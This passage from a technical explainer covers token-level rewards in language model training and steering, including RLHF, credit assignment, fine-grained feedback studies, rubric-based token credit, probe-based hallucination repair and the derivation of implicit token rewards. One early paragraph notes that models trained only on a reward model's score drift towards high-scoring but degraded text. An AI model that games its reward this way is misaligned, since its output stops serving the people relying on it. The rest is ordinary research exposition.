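# Token-level rewards for controlling language model output, and how far the control generalises

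## How a language model writes and how it is rewarded

A token-level reward is a score for a single token, which is a word or part of a word, in a language model's output. Developers use these rewards to shape what a model writes, either by training the model on them or by applying them while it writes. More commonly, they use a sequence-level reward, which is one score for the finished answer. The distinction matters because a language model writes its answer one token at a time.

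### Writing one token at a time

The model starts from a prompt, already split into tokens. From these it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

P(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far.

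Suppose the prompt asks about the end of the Mexican–American War, and the answer so far ends with "signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in". Suppose also that a year is a single token and that only three years have scores high enough to matter. The correct year, 1848, has a score of 4.0, while 1847 has 3.0 and 1846 has 1.0. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or until it reaches a length limit.

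The model in this example writes a false year about three times in ten. Ordinary generation does not revise earlier tokens, so once the model has written 1847, it computes every later token from a prefix that contains the error.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of an answer splits exactly into one term per token. Many token-level rewards use this split.

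### Scoring a finished answer

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions well. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained using the second model's scores as rewards. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case, used about 33,000 prompts for the scoring model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT with the same methods.

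The scoring model, called a reward model, takes a complete prompt and a complete answer and returns one number (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that computes this number from the model's internal state at the last token.

People do not supply that number directly. They mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

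P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair this amounts to minimising the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 1.2 therefore means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

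A sequence-level reward can also come from a program instead of human preferences. For a mathematics problem, the program can check the final answer and give the whole text a single reward of 1 or 0.

### The usual training aim

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained on nothing but its score tends to drift towards text that scores highly and reads badly. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The usual training aim therefore has two parts:

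maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the expected reward over the answers y that the model writes. In the second, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, as the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that π writes. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from the reference model, so 1/β serves as a measure of guidance strength. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the reward.

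The KL divergence can be split by token, just as the log-probability can. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that the divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each next-token choice. Training code can therefore penalise drift from the reference model at each token. If the trained model gives the token 1848 a probability of 0.85 where the reference model gave 0.705, the log-ratio is log(0.85 / 0.705), or about 0.19, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that token is about 0.02. A token that is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model adds slightly to the reward instead, but the expected penalty over the trained model's own output is never negative.

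The reward model's score has no such split, and the whole of it goes on the last token. For an answer of n tokens the rewards look like this, with k for the log-ratio at each token and R for the score:

[−βk₁, −βk₂, …, −βkₙ₋₁, R − βkₙ]

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes this layout, with β left implicit, as the traditional one for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that made the method popular. Strictly speaking, every token already receives a reward, but the penalty on the early tokens depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Because that penalty carries no information about the quality of the text, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls the resulting signal very sparse. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models, which write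 out long working before they answer, have switched the KL penalty off entirely. Every token except the last then receives a reward of zero.

### The credit assignment problem

Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer about the treaty that is accurate and clear except that it gives the wrong year, 1847. Answers with the right year score 1.2, and otherwise similar answers with a wrong year score 0.2. The model gets the year right 70% of the time, so its average score on this prompt is 0.9. This answer scores 0.7 below that average.

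Several common training methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), apply that −0.7 to all 300 tokens. The update lowers the probability of the false year, but it equally penalizes the other 299 tokens, which had nothing wrong with them. Working out which tokens were responsible for a final score is called the credit assignment problem.

Training on a single score can still work, because the errors tend to cancel. For example, ten sampled answers to a prompt might share the same opening sentence. Seven give the right year, 1848, and each pushes that sentence up by 0.3. Three give a false year, 1847, and each pushes it down by 0.7. The total is zero, so the opening sentence stays as it was, while 1848 is still reinforced over 1847. In practice, sampled answers differ in nearly every sentence, and their scores differ for many reasons at once. The errors then cancel only on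 average over many samples, and any one update is noisy, so the drawbacks of a sequence-level reward are mostly that it needs more samples and is less precise.

That drawback should grow with length. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that typical answers run to about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. When a model works through a task over many turns and calls outside tools, the total often reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang calls giving every token the same credit a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained largely on whether the final answer was right, show that it can also produce large gains on texts of many thousands of tokens, so a finer reward has to improve on a coarse method that already works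 tolerably well.

The human comparisons can also miss errors before any training begins. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. One answer names oxygen, silicon and iron, and the other names oxygen, silicon and calcium. The third element should be aluminium, so both answers are wrong at the same point. Whichever answer an annotator prefers, the label doesn't record this mistake.

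### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe problems in which many choices lead to one result. It fits text closely, and *From r to Q* (2024) gives the formal version. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next token, drawn from the vocabulary. Taking an action appends the token to the prefix, so the next state is certain, unlike the state that follows a robot's action or a player's move in a board game. The episode ends with the end-of-answer token.

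There is a rival description, in which the whole answer counts as one action with one reward. Lambert points out that much practical code mixes the two, with one score shared across the answer and a separate KL term for each token. The token-by-token description is the one that gives credit assignment a precise meaning, by way of three quantities:

- The reward is the number a token receives when the model writes it, which in the standard layout is a small charge everywhere except at the end.
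- The value of a prefix is the total reward still to be expected from there, given how the model is likely to continue.
- The advantage of a token is how much better things are expected to turn out after that token than they would on average from the same prefix.

In the treaty example, ignoring the KL penalties, the value (the expected score) just before the year is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.9. Writing 1848 raises the expected score to 1.2, an advantage of +0.3, while writing 1847 lowers it to 0.2, an advantage of −0.7. If only the year affects the score, every other token leaves the expected score unchanged and has an advantage of zero. The false year has a large negative advantage but a reward of zero, because the score arrives only at the end. Reward and advantage are easy to confuse because researchers call both kinds of score "token-level reward".

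A training method would ideally use advantages, but they cannot be measured directly. PPO estimates them with a value network, an extra model that predicts the value at every token and trains alongside the language model. Conventional training therefore already tries to assign credit to individual tokens. Zhang describes the quality of these predictions as debated, and Lambert writes that research has not settled on best practices for learning them. GRPO saves memory by omitting the value network, but it does not assign different credit to different tokens.

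### Training a model and steering a model

A token-level reward has two uses. In training, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This computation is done once, and the finished model then runs without the reward. Changing the balance of aims afterwards normally requires another round of training.

The alternative is to leave the weights frozen and apply the reward while the model writes. At each step, or every few steps, the software adjusts the next-token probabilities or discards unpromising drafts. *TreeBoN* (2024) takes the second approach. It adds up token-level rewards over an unfinished answer to estimate the finished answer's score, and uses that estimate to guide a search over possible continuations. A user can change the strength of the steering, or replace the reward, from one request to the next, but every answer requires extra computation.

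Unlike training on finished answers, steering also requires a usable score for unfinished text. An ordinary reward model has been trained only on complete texts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A half-sentence is out-of-distribution input for such a reward model, meaning that it is unlike the model's training data. Input that resembles the training data is in-distribution. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that shows the difference for a language model. The model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values by arithmetic to reach 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. New hands under that rule are in-distribution, even if those particular cards never appeared together in training. In the out-of-distribution test, the same three cards count as 11, 12 and 13. A model that has learned to read the rule and calculate can still succeed,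 but one that has learned to treat every face card as a 10 will fail.

The reward and the language model can fail separately on unfamiliar data. A reward model fitted to comparisons of everyday chat may misjudge legal advice, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models often generalise poorly across domains. Even with a sound reward, a language model may not apply the behaviour it learned to tasks that were left out of its training.

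Training itself can also create the problem. As the weights change, the model's answers move away from the ones that people compared, while the reward model stays the same. Lambert gives the example of many answers reaching the length limit and stopping mid-sentence. The reward model then has to score truncated texts, which were rare in its training data, and its scores become unpredictable. A common fix is to score only answers that reach their end token and give the rest a fixed penalty.

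## What finer control over a text means in practice

Researchers who say a reward gives finer control may mean that it acts at particular places in the text, on a particular property such as accuracy or politeness, or with a strength that the developer can set. A method can offer one of these without the others. For example, a reward model that grades a whole essay only for accuracy targets a particular property but doesn't identify which passages are inaccurate. Scoring every sentence for toxicity gives feedback at particular places, but on only one property.

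### Where in the text the signal acts

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of rewards tied to specific parts of a text. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model by present standards, to continue web prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, a toxicity detector that scores a text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version of the training rewarded each finished text with 1 minus its score. The other ran the detector after every sentence and rewarded that sentence by the amount the score had fallen since the previous one, or penalised it by the amount the score had risen.

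Suppose an empty text scores 0, and a continuation scores 0.10 after its first sentence, 0.60 after its second and 0.55 after its third. The whole-text version gives a single reward of 0.45 (1 − 0.55) at the end. The sentence version gives −0.10, −0.50 and +0.05, so most of the penalty falls on the second sentence. These rewards add up to −0.55, and for every text the total is exactly 1 less than the whole-text reward. The two versions therefore rank finished texts identically and differ only in where they place the reward.

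Wu and colleagues scored the most toxic of four samples for each prompt and averaged the scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward, and 0.081 after training with the sentence reward, which also took fewer steps. The sentence reward also kept the text more fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, was 9.58 before training, 11.75 with the whole-text reward, and 9.77 with the sentence reward. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so splitting even a short text into a few pieces helped. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers tuned each version separately and ended with a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. The lower weight left the sentence-reward model freer to move away from its reference model.

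Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, carry the same idea down to single tokens. Their method, TOLE, uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a text has a wanted attribute, such as positive sentiment. The reward for a token is the change it causes in that probability, passed through the function σ that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model:

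reward = σ(P(attribute | prefix + token) − P(attribute | prefix))

Suppose a review so far reads "The service was slow, but the food was", and the probability that it is positive is 0.55. If the next token is "superb" and the probability rises to 0.80, the change is 0.25 and the reward is σ(0.25), or 0.56. A token that leaves the probability at 0.55 gets a reward of σ(0), or 0.50, and one that lowers it to 0.30 gets σ(−0.25), or 0.44.

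The reason for scoring the change, and not the probability itself, comes from Bayes' rule. With a perfectly accurate classifier,

P(token | prefix, attribute) = P(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + token) / P(attribute | prefix)

If the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.10, its probability among reviews that turn out positive is 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.55, or about 0.145. In a review that is already clearly positive, the classifier's probability is close to 1 before and after almost any token, so the ratio is also close to 1 and the token deserves little credit, even though the text scores highly. TOLE uses the difference between these probabilities instead of their ratio, so its reward follows the derivation only loosely.

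A model trained on a classifier's score for each token can pick up the classifier's quirks. Li and colleagues therefore sort the rewards into a few bands and add random noise within each band. Tokens in a high band still outrank tokens in a low one, but small differences in score stop mattering. Without this step, control was less accurate and the text was less varied.

TOLE's advantage was largest when it had to produce positive text from prompts that usually lead to negative text. It succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 47.3% for Quark, which both use sentence-level rewards. From neutral prompts, the rates were 97.2% for TOLE, 94.1% for PPO and 95.5% for Quark. A different classifier from the one used in training graded the text, so the gain is less likely to be an artefact of the reward. The difference was smaller when five students scored how well the text matched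 the target emotion, giving TOLE 8.2 out of 10 and Quark 8.0. The toxicity score of the worst of 25 samples fell, on average, from 0.527 to 0.206 with TOLE and to 0.237 with Quark. When Li and colleagues ran TOLE with sentence-level rewards but kept the same banding and noise, it learned markedly more slowly.

### Which property the signal acts on

An answer to a factual question can go wrong in several ways at once. For their second experiment, Wu and colleagues collected feedback by type of error. T5-large, another small model, answered questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with them. Paid annotators marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans whose facts were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted information missing from the answer as a whole. Annotation took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers.

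Two annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) contained irrelevance, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore used one reward model to score the relevance of each sub-sentence, a second to score the facts in each sentence, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer. The relevance and fact models return +1 for a clean piece and −1 for a faulty one. The training code multiplies each score by a weight and places it on the last token of the piece. Human marking thus limits how fine this kind of reward can be, though token labels can also come from other sources.

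Wu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly claims that boiling takes longer there. Its second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, so the first sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for its factual error. The second receives +0.3 and +0.5, and a further +0.3 for completeness is added at the end of the answer. An ordinary preference model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

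The answers improved modestly. The researchers compared this model with one trained on whole-answer preferences from the same annotators. Human judges rated the fine-grained model's answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. As measured by the fact model, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 74.9% before fine-grained training to 81.6% after it, compared with 78.1% after training on whole-answer preferences. The share of relevant sub-sentences stayed at 51.3% with fine-grained training but fell to 48.2% with whole-answer preferences.

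Some of this gain may come from more accurate reward models rather than from where the rewards are placed in the text. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of its test pairs, while the overall preference model did so in 57.2% of its own. It is apparently easier to judge which of two answers leaves out more than to judge which is better overall.

When several properties matter, the developer also has to decide how much each counts at each token. In a restaurant review, "taco" is strong evidence of the cuisine but not of the writer's opinion. Li and colleagues handle this with a "weigher", a small network that uses the language model's internal state at each token to set the share of the reward that comes from each classifier. They tested it on reviews with a required sentiment and cuisine. Compared with a plain average of the two rewards, the weigher raised accuracy on cuisine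 from 78.7% to 86.3% but lowered accuracy on sentiment from 93.7% to 91.3%. When they also required a tense, the weigher raised accuracy on tense from 70.8% to 89.5% and improved accuracy on the other two attributes.

### How strongly the signal acts

The developer can set the strength of each reward by changing its weight relative to the others. Wu and colleagues kept the weight for facts at 0.5 and the weight for completeness at 0.3, and trained three models with different weights for relevance.

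| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |

The last three columns are scores from the reward models, and the completeness score has no fixed scale. Doubling the relevance weight made the answers about a third shorter and much more relevant. It also made them less accurate and less complete, although the weights for those qualities hadn't changed. This is probably because the relevance model penalises background material, and most of the background in these answers came straight from the passages and was therefore correct. The model with a relevance weight of 0.4 answered a question about when France joined the American Revolution by ending with the 1778 alliance and the support that followed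 from Spain and the Dutch, while the other two continued to Britain's declaration of war. The researchers read 30 sets of answers and found this pattern in 24.

Each row of the table needed its own training run, whereas some methods for steering a frozen model let a user adjust several rewards as the model generates text. The KL penalty separately sets the overall strength of the control. In the toxicity experiment, a heavier penalty made the text more fluent but also more toxic.

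### Charging a broken instruction to the words that break it

Developers also train models on rubrics, which are lists of explicit requirements for an answer. A prompt might ask for three paragraphs, a formal tone and no use of the word "ride". A program checks the mechanical requirements and a language model judges the others. Standard training combines these results into one score, so two answers that fail different requirements can receive the same reward.

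*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) traces each verdict back to particular tokens. It uses an extra model, the relevance discriminator, which reads one requirement and one answer and estimates how relevant each token is to that requirement. The discriminator was trained on about 63,000 answers in which a stronger language model had marked the relevant passages. Some were good answers that a language model had edited to break a single requirement with as few changes as possible.

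During reinforcement learning, each token's score for a requirement is its relevance, negated if the answer did not meet the requirement. The method subtracts the mean of these scores within the answer and divides by their standard deviation. It then averages the results over the requirements and adds half of that average to the usual response-level advantage.

Suppose a 100-token answer is required only to avoid "ride" but uses the word once. If that token has a relevance of 1 and the rest have 0, the standardised scores are about −9.9 for "ride" and +0.1 for every other token. With a response-level advantage of −1, the totals are about −6.0 for "ride" and −0.95 for each of the others. The penalty on "ride" is about six times that on any other token, but the 99 tokens that didn't break the instruction still receive nearly the full response-level penalty, because that part applies to the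 whole answer.

Some requirements can't be tied to a particular word in the answer. An instruction to write in capitals applies to the whole answer, so the discriminator marks every token as relevant, including those correctly capitalised. If an answer should begin with "My Answer:" and the "My" is missing, there is no token to penalise for the omission, and the discriminator marks almost nothing. When every token has the same relevance, subtracting the mean removes it, and training relies on the response-level score.

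*Rubrics to Tokens* reports tests on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with the strongest response-level training, the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement rose by an average of 2.5 points, and the share of individual requirements met rose by 1.6 points. The discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time. Rewarding the wrong tokens can be worse than spreading the reward evenly. When random weights replaced the discriminator's estimates, accuracy on IFEval, a common test of instruction following, was 70.4%, compared with 83.0% for even weights and 83.4% before any of this training. On another test, IFBench, random and even weights did equally well.

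In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the language model instead of a discriminator to find the tokens relevant to each check. They run the finished answer through the model again with the information behind every check, such as the required format or the correct result, added to the prompt. They then repeat the run with one check's information left out. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs receive most of the credit or blame for that check, and the total for the answer stays the same.

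In one example, a database query uses "at least 30" where the question calls for "more than 30". The tags around the query earn credit for the correct format, and the query itself earns credit for running without an error. The penalty for the wrong result falls mostly on the faulty comparison. Average accuracy on database queries was higher than when each reward was spread evenly, by 1.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 7-billion one. Only the larger model's gain clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. Scores fell on some individual tests, including a drop of 1.8 points on one test of instruction following.

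### Rewarding a repair

Precision about place does not require a reward for every token. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has used precise detection to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. In Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, the model is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and the task is to write long answers on subjects such as law and biology. The process has four steps:

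- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, locates each checkable claim in the answer.
- Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- If that probability is high enough, the software opens a separate prompt in which the model must keep, retract or correct the claim.
- In training, further probes score the retraction or correction. The software multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and substance, and the product is the reward.

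The model receives one reward for the whole repair, with no separate scores for the tokens in the repair or the original answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, used web search to label the probes' training data. Using Gemini with web search directly as the reward would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The complete system cut hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Out of every 100 false claims that the original model would have made, the reduction breaks down as follows:

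- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 disappear because the software inserts each correction into the answer, and the model makes fewer false claims as it continues from the corrected text.
- 13 disappear because a repair removes them directly, after subtracting any new errors.

The largest share of the reduction comes from leaving repairs in the text, and much of that benefit does not depend on the training. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and its own repairs left in the text. The trained model achieved the same reduction when the software kept its repairs out of the text.

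Detection is also a bottleneck, since the probes caught 56% of the false claims at test time. Of those caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before training, so its lower error rate did not come from saying less. With corrections left in the text, the average fell to 59.1. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so a systematic mistake in its judgements could affect both, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

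### Trade-offs and side effects

Giving each property its own reward does not remove the conflicts between them. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing one reward model at a time. Without the fact reward, the share of relevant sub-sentences rose from 51.6% to 71.6%, but the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became 76% longer. Even with rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, relevance rose during the first 250 training steps and then declined as completeness recovered. Separate rewards let a developer choose how to balance these properties, but none of the weightings Wu and colleagues reported was best on all three.

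Labelling tokens precisely does not guarantee that training will change only those tokens. A language model computes every token with the same weights, so an update aimed at one token also alters others. Prasad and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of their trained model and those of the original. It was only 10–20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, with wide variation between training runs. If training had affected only the unsupported claims, the divergence on supported ones would have been close to zero.

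Training can have side effects on unrelated tasks. One model trained only on instruction following, using the method from *Rubrics to Tokens*, rose from 87.2% to 91.8% on a mathematics test but fell from 69.6% to 66.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Without matching figures for response-level training, it is unclear whether the token-level part of the reward contributed to either change.

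A detailed training signal can also make a model worse. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical and scientific questions. One method trains the model to match, at every token, the probabilities it produces when the rubric is in its prompt. This lowered its average over seven benchmarks from 55.3 to 50.4. Ordinary training with one rubric score per answer raised the average to 60.3, and combining the two methods gave 56.7.

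This token-level signal is flawed because it does not depend on whether the answer met the rubric. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step of such training can lower the expected reward even when the model writes better answers with the rubric in view. For instance, a model with the rubric in its prompt may give almost no probability to one of two equally good wordings. Training to match those probabilities then pushes hard against that wording. The researchers' method, CoCA, uses the shift in probabilities only to decide how to distribute credit among tokens. Whether the answer met each requirement determines the credit's sign and size. CoCA beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 4.2%.

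## How a score for a whole text becomes a score for each token

Token rewards can be derived from the score for the whole answer, so that both have the same goal, unlike the signal that harmed training in the CoCA experiment. The first step is to find the model that exactly maximises the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

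### The best model for a given reward

For a prompt x, the best possible model gives each answer y the probability

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and researchers call π\* the optimal policy.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) reaches this formula with calculus, by setting the derivative of the training aim to zero while holding the sum of the probabilities at 1. A shorter proof appears in the work of Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

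r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the training aim, for any model π, into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The quantity β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the single best model.

The smaller β is, the more the reward shifts the odds between two answers to the same prompt. The formula multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(difference in reward / β). In the treaty example, the right year gets 1 point more reward than a false one, and the reference model writes it about 70% of the time. With β at 1, the odds of the right year rise by a factor of 2.7 and its probability reaches 86%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and a false year appears roughly once in 50,000 answers. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model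 stays at zero, however high its reward.

This formula applies to whole answers, but generating text with a language model requires probabilities for the next token. Computing Z(x) directly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible answers of 300 tokens.

### The value of an unfinished text

The optimal probability of a next token follows from the rules of probability. Add up the optimal probabilities of all answers that begin with the prefix and that token, then divide by the total for all answers that begin with the prefix. Z(x) cancels, and what remains depends on one quantity, the value of a prefix s:

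V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r / β) | s]

The average runs over the continuations that the reference model would write from s. A finished text has nothing left to average over, so its value is its reward. The next-token probability is then

π\*(token | s) = π_ref(token | s) · exp((V(s + token) − V(s)) / β)

TOLE's derivation from Bayes' rule has the same structure, with the probability of a positive review in place of the average of exp(r / β). Taking logarithms gives the central result:

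β log(π\*(token | s) / π_ref(token | s)) = V(s + token) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the change in value that the token causes, which is the ideal token reward. It equals the left-hand side, which is β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived this for language models in *From r to Q*, building on earlier work in reinforcement learning. Their version also covers tasks in which each token earns its own reward, which is added to the change in value.

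The token rewards are changes in value, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added over a whole answer. Each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value of the prompt alone. Since V(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt, the sum ranks those answers in the same order as the original reward.

This value differs from the plain average score in the treaty example because exponentiating before averaging gives extra weight to continuations with high rewards. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the value approaches the plain average when β is very large and the highest available reward when β is close to zero. It is also the highest expected reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any model could achieve from that prefix.

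### A complete example with two tokens

As an example, a language has two tokens, a and b, and every text in it is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at each position, and β is 1. The text aa has a reward of 2, ab has 0, and ba and bb each have 1.

The value at the start is the log of the average of e², e⁰, e¹ and e¹. That average is 3.456, so the value is 1.240. After *a*, only e² and e⁰ remain. Their average is 4.195, so the value is 1.434. After *b*, both continuations have a reward of 1, so the value is 1.

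If the first token is *a*, the value rises from 1.240 to 1.434, so that token gets a reward of 0.194. If the second token is also *a*, the value rises to 2, for a reward of 0.566. If the second token is *b*, the value drops to 0, for a reward of −1.434.

| Text | Reward for whole text | First token | Second token | Sum of token rewards | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
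| ab | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |

Each sum is the whole text's reward minus 1.240. The optimal model writes "a" as the first token with probability 0.5 × exp(0.194), or 0.607. It then writes another "a" with probability 0.5 × exp(0.566), or 0.881. Their product is 0.534, which matches the formula for whole texts.

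The kind of average matters for the first token. Under the reference model, the plain average reward is 1 after either a or b, so a reward based on plain averages would treat the two tokens as equally good. But a model that starts with a can then favour aa over ab, while a model that starts with b gains nothing from its next choice. The optimal model's expected reward after a is 0.881 × 2, or 1.762. Subtracting its KL penalty of 0.328 leaves 1.434, the value found above. The value after a is only 1.05 at β = 10, where moving away from the reference model is heavily penalised, and 1.93 at β = 0.1.

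Many training methods use plain averages because they can estimate them from the scores of sampled answers. Zhang shows that reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage generally leads to a different model from π\*. In the example, one such update leaves the probability of a as the first token at 0.5 and gives aa a probability of 0.440 instead of 0.534. A second update, starting from the improved model, would begin to favour a as the first token, because the plain average after a has risen to 1.762.

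### Reading token rewards from two models' probabilities

The central result also works in reverse. If a model is already optimal for some reward, its probabilities and those of the reference model determine the ideal token rewards, so there is no need to compute any values.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, makes this practical. It takes the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of answers and replaces each reward with β log(π / π_ref) for that answer. The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. Minimising the loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO was derived for whole answers, but the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, as the log-probability is. The scaled log-ratio is called an implicit reward because no part of the model was built to output it.

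*From r to Q* examines the implicit token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. One post asked whether to negotiate a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention a $250,000 offer and a management position. The rewards changed mainly on the tokens of these two errors, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. The example was hand-picked, and the paper presents it as qualitative evidence, not a measurement.

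*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) extends the idea to data that record only whether a finished answer was right. A reward model defined as a log-ratio and trained on those labels also gives a score for each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for the finished answer, but users of the model rely on the partial totals.

The partial totals are guaranteed to be correct only if the fit is exact for every possible answer, and real data fall far short of that. If the two-token data contain only comparisons between aa and ab, the log-ratio for the first token cancels from the loss because both texts start with a. The comparisons determine how much better a is than b in second place, but any probability for a in first place fits them equally well. The probability the model gives a in first place therefore depends on its starting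 point and on how it generalises from other data.

A log-ratio between two arbitrary models is always the ideal token reward for some goal, though possibly not the intended one. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested log-ratios obtained by showing a model extra information. On competition mathematics, they scored each token by comparing its probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a misleading one. A correct solution received a higher average score than an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, about what chance would give. On biology questions, where a different model saw the correct answer, the figure was between 81% and 92%. The formula was similar in both cases, so whether such a score tracks success has to be checked for each task.

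### Adding rewards without changing the goal

The ideal token rewards are one of many ways to divide up a score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a whole family of additions to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged. The method is called potential-based shaping. It starts with any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each prefix. Each token's reward then becomes

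new reward = old reward + Φ(prefix + token) − Φ(prefix)

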